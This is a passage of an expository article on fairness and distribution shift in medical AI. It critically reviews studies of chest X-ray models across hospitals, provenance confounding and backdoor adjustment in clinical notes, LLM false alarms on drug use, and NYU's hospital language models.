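The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of sick patients the model labels healthy, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients it labels sick. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates. In this invented example, a model reads X-rays from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 of each are sick.

| | Sick patients missed | FNR | Healthy patients flagged | FPR | Accuracy |
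|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 of 100 | 20% | 90 of 900 | 10% | 89% |
| Women | 30 of 100 | 30% | 45 of 900 | 5% | 92.5% |

The FNR gap between women and men is 10 points and the FPR gap is 5. The model is more accurate for women, although it misses a larger share of their disease. If groups were defined by sex alone, men would therefore be the group with the worst accuracy.

### 3,456 models from one hospital

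Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a set of 357,167 X-rays from Boston. Each network predicted one of four labels: fluid around the lungs (effusion), air trapped around a lung (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or "no finding". They trained 3,456 models, one for each combination of four labels, four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and race combined with sex), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The study's other five datasets came from Stanford, Bethesda (two sets), Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam.

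Yang and colleagues focused on missed disease, so for the three diseases they measured the gap in false negative rate (FNR) between groups. For "no finding", a positive prediction labels the patient healthy, so a false positive is the harmful error and they measured the gap in false positive rate (FPR) instead. They compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, Black with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men.

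With ERM, the gaps between age groups reached 30 points. To test whether the networks had encoded demographic information, the researchers froze each network's features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from them. Models whose features predicted these attributes better tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in the pneumothorax task. These correlations don't prove that the models used the information, since a network can encode a patient's sex without relying on it.

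Group DRO and adversarial training both closed the gaps on held-out Boston patients. Zhang and Li used adversarial training to hide the hospital, and here it hides the patient's group. For cardiomegaly, ERM had an FNR gap of 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults, and both methods could close it at a similar AUC. All these groups were in the training data, so this was a success under subpopulation shift.

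Even in Boston, models with smaller error gaps between age groups for "no finding" tended to have larger differences in calibration between those groups, with a correlation of −0.85. Some conflict is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group, because even with equal error rates, a positive prediction is less reliable in the group where the disease is rarer.

### Accuracy on the line

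In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets, including the satellite images and wildlife photos from WILDS, the points fell close to a straight line. When they do, accuracy may drop a lot for every model, but the models keep their order, so developers can choose the best one without data from the new site. The correlation was weaker on Camelyon17-WILDS, where identical training runs had scored very differently at the fifth hospital.

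Yang and colleagues found a high correlation between AUC in Boston and AUC elsewhere for all 16 pairs of task and attribute. The correlations between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere were mixed.

| Correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, so a model that was fair between age groups in Boston was very likely to be fair elsewhere. For pneumothorax and the combination of race and sex, the correlation was −0.50.

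A negative correlation can easily arise when a shift affects one group more than the other. Suppose a new hospital's scanner makes every model miss six more of every 100 sick women than it did in Boston, but has no effect on men. A model that missed men and women at equal rates in Boston now has a gap of six points. Another model missed five more men than women per 100 in Boston, so its gap shrinks to one point, which makes it the fairer of the two at the new hospital.

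The age results need some caution, because Yang and colleagues merged the five outside datasets for this comparison. Patients over 80 make up 22.6% of the Alicante data but only 0.9% of the larger Bethesda set, where adults under 40 are three times as common as in Alicante. A gap between old and young in the merged data may therefore partly reflect differences between hospitals. The race results don't have this problem, because Stanford's was the only outside dataset that recorded race.

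### Where the new gap comes from

The gap at a new hospital is the old gap plus the difference in how much the move affects each group. For women and men,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}}=\text{gap}_{\text{old}}+\Delta_{\text{women}}-\Delta_{\text{men}}$$

where Δ is the change in a group's error rate. Yang and colleagues applied this to an ERM model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding". At Stanford the FPR gap between women and men was −0.1 points, effectively zero. In Boston it was 3.2 points, because the share of sick women whom the model called healthy rose by 3.9 points and the share of sick men by only 0.8. (The rounded figures add up to 3.0.) A fairness method applied at Stanford could have done nothing about the old gap, because there was none to remove.

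AUC can transfer when fairness doesn't, partly because error rates depend on the threshold and AUC does not. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 0.5 in another. With a threshold of 1, the model wrongly flags 16% of the first group and 31% of the second, a gap of 15 points. If another hospital's scanner lowered these scores by 1, the rates would fall to 2% and 7%, and the gap to about 4 points. If sick patients' scores also fell by 1, each group's AUC would stay the same.

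There is good evidence that thresholds matter for real X-rays. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) fitted simple classifiers for 13 findings to the features of nine pretrained image networks. They tested the resulting 117 models separately in Boston and at Stanford. No model showed a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. However, 107 models had a significant FPR gap at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 models had a significant gap, with a median of 6 extra false alarms.

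Both hospitals' patients were split into training and test sets, so this isn't a test at an unseen site, but it shows that the size of a gap can depend on where one measures it. Small differences in AUC may also have gone undetected because the test data included only 552 Hispanic patients. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in another 299 models, some of which used networks pretrained on racially balanced data. They suggest that hospitals check the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

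Yang and colleagues had already reset the threshold for each dataset to the one with the highest F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of sick patients found. That would cancel a uniform change in the model's scores like the one in the scanner example. But the best threshold for F1 also depends on how common the disease is, and pneumothorax appears in 0.3% of the Alicante images and 28.4% of the smaller Bethesda set. Resetting a threshold requires labelled X-rays from the new hospital, which developers often lack.

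Results can be much worse without any adjustment. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models moved between datasets usually still detected most of the disease but flagged many more healthy patients. In some cases they caught over 90% of sick patients but also flagged nearly everyone else. A model that flags everybody has an FNR gap of zero, so a small gap means little without the error rates themselves. For rare findings, *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) found that accounting for patient groups when setting thresholds could reduce missed diagnoses, but FNRs remained high.

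### Choosing a fair model in advance

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for using only the training hospital's data to pick a model that will be fair elsewhere. They first discarded models whose AUC in Boston was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model. They then used each rule to select one of the remaining models and measured how much its fairness gap at an outside site exceeded that of the fairest model available there. They averaged this excess over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute.

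The best rule was to choose the model whose features predicted the patient's group least accurately. It led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The paper shows the size of this advantage only in a chart. The P value, about 10⁻⁹³, doesn't measure it, because the test compared 1,000 random resamples of the results for each rule, and more resamples would have made the P value even smaller. Among training methods, adversarial training had the lowest average excess gap, which fits the same explanation. Even so, a rule that does best on average over 42 combinations can do worse than another rule at a particular hospital.

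Adversarial training requires a label for each patient's group. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, did without these labels by randomly rotating, stretching and otherwise distorting the training X-rays. Their models' features revealed less about patients' demographics, and disparities in error rates fell by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes.

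Hiding demographic information isn't always desirable, because age or sex can be a genuine predictor of disease. Reducing one gap can also widen another. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, combining balanced sampling with adversarial training reduced a pneumonia model's excess false alarms among women but widened the gap between the sexes in how much pneumonia the model detected.

A hospital can check whether a model is fair there by measuring the gaps between groups of its own patients, but few studies give even a first indication of what it will find. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies in another branch of medical imaging, found that 35% tested their model at an outside centre and 14% compared groups of patients. Testing for fairness at a new site requires doing both at once, which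 is the hybrid setting.

### When the hospital itself is the clue

A hospital can be an attribute of the training data, like a patient's sex, as well as a new place to use a model. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes an experiment that mixes X-rays from Boston and Stanford. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford. At test time the proportions were reversed. ERM's accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing, because the model had learned to tell the hospitals apart.

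The training data includes both sick and healthy patients from each hospital, so this is a subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues built a larger and much less balanced version, CXRMultisite, for their 2023 benchmark.

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumonia, Boston | 299,089 | 88.5% |
| No pneumonia, Stanford | about 33,200 | 9.8% |
| Pneumonia, Stanford | about 5,200 | 1.5% |
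| Pneumonia, Boston | 574 | 0.2% |

(The two middle rows follow from the 90% rule. The benchmark's description assigns most healthy patients to Stanford, but the Stanford dataset has only about 223,000 images, too few for the largest group. The hospitals are probably the other way round, as they are here.)

The hospital is therefore a strong predictor of pneumonia. About 13.5% of the Stanford images show it, compared with 0.2% of the Boston images, a roughly 70-fold difference. Yet ERM's average accuracy of 98.3% is what a model would get by predicting "no pneumonia" for every image. That is consistent with the worst-group accuracy of 0.0% in the detailed results, but not with the 50.1% in the summary table.

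ERM therefore fails mostly because pneumonia is rare. Even at Stanford, the risk is 13.5%, well below the usual threshold of 50%, so knowing the hospital isn't enough to trigger a positive prediction. Balanced softmax in effect lowers the threshold to the overall rate of pneumonia, about 1.7%. That lies between the two hospitals' rates, which explains why balanced softmax behaved almost exactly like a model that recognized only the hospital.

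Testing the same model at a third hospital would be domain generalization. Giving more weight to the 574 Boston patients with pneumonia could weaken the false clue, but it wouldn't provide any information about the third hospital's images.

In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) ran a test with a third hospital, using the ordinary datasets without the artificial 90% rule. The table gives the average AUC over five findings.

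| Training data | Held-out patients, same source | Stanford | Bethesda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Stanford | 0.79 | | 0.76 |
| Boston and Stanford | 0.82 | | 0.77 |
| Boston and Bethesda | 0.85 | 0.69 | |

Training on both Boston and Stanford raised the AUC in Bethesda by only 0.01 over training on either alone. Training on Boston and Bethesda together lowered the AUC at Stanford from 0.73, with Boston alone, to 0.69. The combined dataset had fewer than half as many images as the Boston one, so the drop may be due to its size rather than to the second hospital.

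To look for hidden clues, Ong Ly and colleagues also trained models on X-rays with all the pixels shuffled, which destroys the anatomy and leaves only the mix of light and dark. On shuffled images from the same source, the Boston model still had an AUC of 0.63, and the model trained on Boston and Bethesda had 0.68. On shuffled images from other hospitals, both were close to 0.5, the score for guessing. Brightness was linked to disease in the training data, but that link didn't help the models predict disease at other hospitals.

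Such clues can also exist within one hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* that all six models they tested did worse on images without drains. These include images of untreated patients, whom a model could help most.

### Group DRO across four CT centres

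Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, trained a small network to detect COVID-19 in CT scans from four hospitals, using the hospitals as the groups for Group DRO. All four hospitals supplied training scans, so the test is one of subpopulation shift, although the paper presents its problem as a shift between hospitals. The score is F1, averaged over the two classes (scans with and without COVID-19) and the four hospitals.

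Their version of Group DRO adds a penalty intended to stop one centre from taking all the weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_g w_g\,\ell_g+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\Vert\,u)$$

Here ℓ_g is the loss at centre g, w_g is its weight, u gives every centre equal weight, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.804 |
| Focal loss, which emphasizes hard cases | 0.827 |
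| Group DRO, α = 0 | 0.817 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.1 | 0.824 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.3 | 0.726 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.5 | 0.835 |

The best version beat weighted cross-entropy by 3.1 points but focal loss by only 0.8. Even these margins are weak evidence, because the scores come from the same 308 validation scans that Johnny and colleagues used to compare settings, and they give no figures for variation between runs. As the equations are written, the penalty depends only on the weights w, and the rule that updates those weights doesn't contain α, so changing α should have no direct effect on what the network learns. The scores drop by almost ten points at α = 0.3 and recover at 0.5, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of α.

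Every Group DRO setting scored below 0.5 at one centre, which Johnny and colleagues attribute to an unfamiliar scanner or protocol. A simpler explanation is that the centre has no COVID-19 scans in the validation set, so the F1 for COVID-19 there has to be zero and the score can't exceed 0.5. The best model's score there, 0.489, corresponds to 43 correct answers out of 45.

In a second task, the network distinguished two lung cancers, COVID-19 and healthy lungs, and the eight groups combined diagnosis with sex. Only five training scans showed squamous cell cancer in women. Group DRO raised the F1 for that group from 0.462 with focal loss to 0.636 at the best setting, but other settings gave scores from 0.316 to 0.526. Neither task included a fifth centre, so the study can't show whether a better balance between the sexes would hold at another hospital.

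## Finding drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals

The Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC) holds 4,405 short passages about patients' lives, including their work, housing and drug use. Researchers have used it to test both domain generalization and subpopulation shift. In the domain generalization test, systems trained only on passages from a Boston hospital were tested on passages from the University of Washington. The best score fell from 0.901 to 0.774, though roughly half of that drop came from a harder test set. In a 2026 test of subpopulation shift, the training data included both sources, but the source with more drug use in training had less of it at test time. A standard network had a worst-group accuracy of 0.83. Discarding training passages until source and drug use were unrelated raised it to 0.87, while methods that enforce invariance between sources showed little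 improvement beyond what chance could explain.

### Why drug use looks twice as common in Washington

The Boston passages come from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database behind the notes task in SubpopBench. The others come from the University of Washington and Harborview medical centers, which Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) treat as one source in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*. They reduced the detailed annotations to a yes-or-no label for drug abuse, which is positive if a passage records any current or past drug use. Of the 2,528 Washington passages, 1,040 (41.1%) are positive, compared with 371 of the 1,877 from MIMIC (19.8%). They think the difference reflects how the passages were sampled at each site, not how common drug abuse is there.

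One part of the sampling was active learning, in which a model helps to choose the examples that people will label. Most randomly chosen passages say that the patient doesn't use drugs, so annotators would learn little from reading thousands of them. Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen (2020), in *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning*, trained a classifier to predict five facts about each unlabelled passage, one each for alcohol, drugs, tobacco, employment and living situation. They then searched for a batch B of passages with a high total score:

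$$Q(B)=\sum_{i\in B}(1-s_i)^{0.1}\,u_i$$

Here u_i is the classifier's uncertainty about passage i, summed over the five predictions, and s_i is the passage's similarity to the most similar other passage in the batch. A plain denial of drug use scores low because the classifier is almost certain about it. A passage that describes past heroin use and current marijuana use is harder to classify and scores high. Mentions of current or past drug use were 151% more frequent in the actively selected passages than in the random ones.

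About 56% of the Washington passages and 42% of the MIMIC passages came from active selection. This difference can't explain most of the gap in prevalence. If random passages mentioned drug use equally often at both sources, and actively selected passages mentioned it 2.51 times as often, the ratio of the two prevalences would be (0.44 + 0.56 × 2.51) / (0.58 + 0.42 × 2.51), or about 1.13. The actual ratio is 2.1.

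The test passages, all randomly chosen, also differ, with about 40 mentions of actual drug use per 100 passages in Washington and 10 per 100 in MIMIC. (One passage can contain several mentions, so these aren't prevalences.) Much of the remaining difference may still come from which notes and patients were included. The MIMIC passages all come from discharge summaries of intensive-care patients. The Washington ones come from emergency, admission, progress and discharge notes, and Ding and colleagues describe the patients as having chronic pain. A hospital that ran a classifier on all its notes would probably find a different rate from either of these.

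### Training on MIMIC and testing on Washington

A 2022 competition used SHAC to test domain generalization. Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner (2023) report the results of the 15 participating teams in *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health*. The task required much more detail than a yes-or-no label. For a sentence such as "quit heroin in 2015", a system had to find the mention of drug use, classify it as past, and mark the words that give the drug and the date. The score is F1 over all such details, with all five topics combined.

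A Microsoft team had the highest score in each part. It used a version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to write out the facts in each passage in a fixed format.

| Training passages | Test passages | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (1,504) | MIMIC (373, random) | 0.901 |
| MIMIC (1,504) | Washington (2,010, about 69% actively selected) | 0.774 |
| MIMIC and Washington (3,514) | Washington (518, random) | 0.889 |

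The middle row is an example of domain generalization, since the system had no labelled Washington passages in training. The system's F1 was 12.7 points lower than on MIMIC. Recall fell further (from 0.893 to 0.740) than precision (from 0.909 to 0.811), so the system's main weakness at the new site was failing to find facts in the notes.

But the test sets aren't equally hard. Active selection favours passages that confuse a classifier, and the organizers had reused Washington's training passages as test data. On the 259 randomly chosen Washington test passages, the top three teams scored only about 4 points lower on finding mentions and 7 points lower on their details than the top three on MIMIC. Roughly half of the overall drop therefore comes from the choice of passages.

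The last row allows a rough mixed-to-test comparison, which suggests that random Washington passages are not much harder than MIMIC ones for a system trained on both. However, the training set more than doubled in size, so some of the improvement may come from having more examples of any kind.

Some of the errors at Washington came from note templates with blanks after "Tobacco use", "Alcohol" and "Drug Use". Systems trained on MIMIC labeled unfilled blanks as positive findings. They also missed unfamiliar wording, such as "nicotine" for tobacco or "undomiciled" for homeless, and didn't recognize the names of local shelters. Scores fell most for living situation, by 17 points on the classification of details. Homelessness accounts for 26% of the living situations in Washington's random test passages but only 2% of MIMIC's, so the training data had few examples of it.

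Drug use transferred better than living situation. In general, though, systems were better at recognizing that a patient doesn't use a substance than at classifying current or past use. A system would therefore score lower overall at a hospital with more drug use, even if it handled each type of mention equally well at both sites. The competition thus also includes a change in the proportions of these mentions, and a single F1 score can't separate its effect from that of unfamiliar wording.

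### When the proportions change within each source

A classifier trained on both sources can learn to associate templates and phrases typical of Washington with drug abuse, because they occur together in the training data. Ding and colleagues call this confounding by provenance (the source of a text). It causes errors if the prevalence of drug abuse at each source later changes, for example because Washington stops selecting difficult passages and runs the classifier on routine notes.

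Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call such a change provenance shift. In their notation, Y is the label, Z is the source, and the shift means that

$$P^{\text{train}}(Y\mid Z)\neq P^{\text{test}}(Y\mid Z)$$

They also describe how a clue about the source affects a prediction. If a feature x of the text is related to the label only through the source, then

$$P(Y\mid x)=\sum_z P(Y\mid z)\,P(z\mid x)$$

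If a template has a 90% chance of coming from Washington, SHAC's prevalences imply a 0.9 × 41.1 + 0.1 × 19.8 = 39% chance of drug abuse based on the template alone. If the two sources swapped prevalences, the template would still identify Washington equally well, but the correct chance of drug abuse would be 22%.

Whether this is a subpopulation shift depends on the groups. The joint distribution of text, label and source has three factors:

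$$P(x,y,z)=P(z)\,P(y\mid z)\,P(x\mid y,z)$$

Provenance shift is a subpopulation shift if each combination of source and label is a group, provided that positive and negative passages at each source look the same as before. Each group then has mixture weight P(z)P(y|z) and distribution P(x|y,z), and only the weights change. If the groups are the sources alone, provenance shift is not a subpopulation shift, because each group's distribution, P(y|z)P(x|y,z), changes with the prevalence, and the definition requires it to stay fixed.

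Swapping SHAC's prevalences shows the difference:

| | Washington, drug abuse | Washington, none | MIMIC, drug abuse | MIMIC, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC as it is | 23.6% | 33.8% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Prevalences swapped | 11.4% | 46.0% | 17.5% | 25.1% |

The shares of all four cells change, but Washington supplies 57.4% of the passages in both rows, so a developer who tracked only the mix of sources would not notice the change. Tan and colleagues define subpopulation shift as a change in the mix of sources, so they list provenance shift as a separate problem.

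In simulations, the kinds of passages within a cell stay the same because researchers draw at random from each cell. This is less safe to assume in a real hospital. If Washington replaced its actively selected passages with routine ones, it would have fewer positive passages, and they would be simpler, with fewer accounts of several drugs at once. The kinds of passages within cells would then have changed, so worst-group accuracy from the old data would no longer be a lower bound on accuracy.

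### Backdoor adjustment

Ding and colleagues tested a remedy that Landeiro and Culotta had adapted for text from causal inference, where statisticians use it to remove the influence of a common cause. It has two steps. First, the developer gives a logistic regression the source z as an extra input alongside the text features x:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x,z)}{P(y=0\mid x,z)}=\beta_0+\beta^{\top}x+v\,\gamma_z$$

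The number v, usually 10 in the experiments, makes the source input large, so a small coefficient γ_z can represent the difference in prevalence. Because training penalizes large coefficients, the model is then less likely to spread that difference over words typical of one hospital.

At prediction time, the method treats the source as unknown. It makes one prediction for each possible source and averages them, using each source's share of the training data as its weight:

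$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

The model might predict a 60% chance that a passage records drug abuse if the passage came from Washington and a 30% chance if it came from MIMIC. If each source supplied half of the training data, the adjusted prediction is 45%, whichever source the passage actually came from.

Ding and colleagues pooled all of SHAC and drew 2,000 passages for training and 500 for testing. Half of the Washington training passages were positive, compared with a fifth of those from MIMIC. In the test data, they varied α, the ratio of MIMIC's prevalence to Washington's, from its training value of 0.4 down towards 0 and up to as much as 10. Each test set had the same overall prevalence and mix of sources as its training set. They also tried different mixes of the two sources, which gave 1,287 settings in total, and repeated each one five times. They measured performance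 by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision across all possible cut-offs.

The adjustment helped when the positives moved towards MIMIC. With simple word indicators as the text features, the adjusted model's AUPRC stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the plain model's ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 and fell behind by 0.02 to 0.04. With Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a passage into 384 numbers, the advantage reached 0.04 to 0.06 at the largest shifts.

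When the positives moved further towards Washington, however, the plain model scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher with either kind of features. Washington already had more drug abuse in training, so a larger difference in the same direction makes its typical wording an even better clue, which the plain model uses and the adjusted model does not. Backdoor adjustment therefore lowers performance slightly if the link between hospital and drug abuse persists or grows stronger, and improves it by a larger amount if the link reverses. Like AUC, AUPRC can change with the mix even when the model and the cells stay the same.

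Using a larger language model doesn't remove the need for adjustment. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, repeated the test with features from Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to AUPRC against the logarithm of α, so a slope of zero would mean no sensitivity to the shift. With 48% of all passages positive, the absolute slope without adjustment was 0.044 for Sentence-BERT and 0.024 for Llama 2. But with 20% positive, the smallest Llama 2 was only slightly less sensitive than the simple word indicators, with slopes of 0.012 and 0.016 respectively. At that prevalence, adjustment reduced Sentence-BERT's slope from 0.035 to 0.005.

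### Reversing the link completely

DeconDTN-Toolkit is a software library that creates provenance shifts of a chosen strength and compares methods for coping with them. Its main test trains BERT on data in which one source's prevalence is a quarter of the other's. Half of all passages are positive and half come from each source, so the two prevalences must average 50%. If the lower is p, then p + 4p = 100%, which gives 20% and 80%. The test data reverse them:

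| | Source A, positive | Source A, negative | Source B, positive | Source B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Reversed test | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

A model that predicted from the source alone would be right 80% of the time on data like the training set and 20% of the time after the reversal. This change is much more severe than the one in Ding and colleagues' training data or any in SHAC itself.

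The toolkit also includes MIMIC-Location, which has the same task as MIMICNotes, predicting death from a patient's early notes. Its two "sources" are groups of patients at the same Boston hospital. One group was admitted through the emergency room, and the other by physician referral or for a normal delivery. MIMIC-Location therefore tests only changed proportions.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed data, averaged over five runs.

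| Method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| CORAL | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Downsampling discards passages from the larger cells until all four are the same size, and upsampling repeats passages from the smaller ones. With cells of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, downsampling keeps only 40% of the training data. The SHAC training set has about 1,300 passages, so roughly 520 remain. The model trained on them still does better than ERM trained on the full set.

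The gains from downsampling are about two and a half standard errors on SHAC and nearly three on MIMIC-Location. CORAL and IRM gained two or three points over ERM, which is within the variation between runs. Choosing carefully when to stop training could not fix ERM either, because even the checkpoint that scored best on the reversed data was far less accurate there than on data like the training set.

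All of these scores on MIMIC-Location are poor. Random guessing would give a worst-group accuracy of about 0.50, so downsampling's 0.47 means the model relies less on the false clue, but not that it can predict deaths. With only about 1,000 training patients, it may have learned little besides that clue. SHAC is an easier task because passages usually state drug use explicitly, which probably explains why ERM performed so well there.

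### What the groups are

Tan and colleagues don't state which groups their worst-group accuracy compares, but the groups are probably the sources. They describe metrics for each source and for the worst one. They also report that a fixed model's worst-group accuracy changes almost linearly with the logarithm of α, which explains between 86% and 97% of the variation on the three datasets with distinct sources. If the groups were the four cells, a fixed model's accuracy in each would stay the same apart from sampling noise, so its worst-group accuracy would not change steadily with α.

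Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is right for 80% of the cases that fit the training pattern at their source and 26% of those that contradict it. If 80% of cases fit the pattern, as in the training set, its accuracy at each source is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 26 = 69%. If the proportions are reversed, so that only 20% fit, its accuracy is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 26 = 37%, the same as ERM's score on MIMIC-Location. Accuracy in the worst cell is 26% in both cases. The published scores therefore depend on both the model's weaknesses and the proportions in the test data, and accuracy in the worst cell can be no higher than those scores.

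The straight line follows from the same arithmetic. Accuracy at a source is the average of the accuracies in its two cells, weighted by prevalence, so it changes linearly with prevalence. Here, prevalence at one source is α/(1 + α), which rises almost steadily from 9% to 91% as the base-10 logarithm of α goes from −1 to 1. Tan and colleagues recommend testing a model on many artificial mixtures before use to map how its performance declines, but a developer can calculate the whole curve from the accuracies in the four cells. Tan and colleagues also suggest watching α in incoming data to estimate current performance, but calculating α requires labels, and with enough labels a developer can measure accuracy directly.

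Accuracy on familiar data didn't predict accuracy after the reversal, whereas it does in other datasets with the "accuracy on the line" pattern. But the comparison used only five ERM runs per dataset, and their accuracies on familiar data differed little, so a trend would have been very hard to detect.

### Why sources are the wrong groups for training

The distinction between sources and cells also helps explain the weak results for Group DRO and CORAL, because the toolkit uses the sources as groups for both methods. A model that relies on the source clue is wrong for 20% of the training cases at A and 20% at B. Neither source has a clearly higher loss, so Group DRO would barely change their weights. If the four cells were the groups, the two small ones would have a clearly higher loss, and Group DRO would give them more weight.

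CORAL can even discourage the right feature. A feature that equals 1 when a passage truly records drug abuse and 0 otherwise would have a mean of 0.8 at one source and 0.2 at the other, so CORAL would add a penalty of 0.6² = 0.36 for using it, before multiplying by the penalty's strength. Comparing the sources separately for positive and negative passages would avoid this. CDANN, an adversarial method that takes the label into account in this way, matched downsampling on SHAC with 0.87 but only equalled ERM on MIMIC-Location.

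Balancing the cells works because it removes the link between source and label from the training data, so it should help only when that link exists. When Yang and colleagues balanced death and sex in their clinical notes task, the results hardly changed, because the two were almost unrelated. When Tan and colleagues imposed the 20% and 80% pattern on the same task, with sex in place of the source, downsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 0.28 to 0.51.

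With a fully trainable network, backdoor adjustment scored only 0.52 on SHAC, compared with 0.83 for ERM. However, Tan and colleagues used its default settings and left it out of their main comparison because it wasn't designed for such networks. Their advice to consider it for models that fail a stress test therefore makes more sense for a logistic regression on fixed text features, as in the 2023 experiments, than for a fully trainable BERT model.

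### Misleading clues within one hospital

Clues other than a passage's source can also mislead a model. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the MIMIC passages to test whether language models infer drug use from drinking or smoking. They counted how often each model reported drug use in passages that record none. This compares groups within one hospital, as in subpopulation shift, though most of the models had no training on SHAC. The table shows results for two sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model.

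| Model and method | False alarms, patient drinks | False alarms, no drinking recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Llama 70B, warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on MIMIC passages | 32.4% | 12.2% |

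Every remedy reduced false alarms for both groups. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between their false alarm rates from 37 points to 27, but the ratio grew from 2.3 to 5. Some of the improvement may come from models predicting drug use less often, which would also make them miss more real cases. Sakib and colleagues report only false alarms, so their results don't show whether this happened.

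They also deleted the mentions of alcohol to see whether these caused the errors. The false alarm rate for patients who drink fell from 66.2% to 55.2% with the 70B model, and from 32.4% to 26.9% with the fine-tuned one. The mentions contribute, but most of the gap remains without them, so something else in these passages must also lead the models to predict drug use.

Among patients who drink, the 70B model, prompted with instructions alone, raised false alarms for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women. Judging from the percentages, this comparison involved only 104 men and 41 women, so the gap is barely two standard errors. With Qwen-72B, a model of similar size, the gap reversed, with false alarms for 60.6% of men and 68.3% of women, although Sakib and colleagues describe the disparity as persisting across models.

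## Hospital language models tested at other hospitals and across patient groups

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has trained two language models, NYUTron (2023) and Lang1 (2026), on its own clinical notes. Lang1 predicted readmission for patients at a Boston hospital almost as well when trained on New York outcomes (an AUC of 0.664) as when trained on Boston outcomes (0.677). The evidence on patient groups is weaker, because Lang1's developers report only that the model does better than chance in each group. When a model is built on a general language model with undisclosed training data, it can also be hard to establish that this data included nothing from the test hospital.

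### NYUTron in Manhattan and Brooklyn

In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model, NYUTron, to fill in hidden words in 7.25 million notes written at four New York hospitals about 387,144 patients. They then fine-tuned it on discharge notes labelled with whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days.

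NYUTron had an AUC of 0.841 on notes from the same years as its training data, 0.802 on notes from the following seven months, and 0.787 in a live trial in early 2022. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 82% of the patients who returned, but only 21% of its warnings were correct. These rates imply that it flagged almost 45% of all discharges. The later tests covered new periods at the same hospitals, so they don't show how well NYUTron would work elsewhere.

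Jiang and colleagues pretrained separate versions of the model on notes from Manhattan, from Brooklyn or from all four hospitals. They fine-tuned each version on readmission labels from either Manhattan or Brooklyn, then tested it in both places. Every version did better at a hospital when it was fine-tuned on that hospital's labels. Pretraining on notes from all four hospitals gave the best results at both. The paper shows the scores for each site only in a figure, but the sizes of the datasets suggest how valuable local labels were. In Brooklyn, fine-tuning on 113,275 labelled notes from Brooklyn worked better than fine-tuning on 296,519 from Manhattan.

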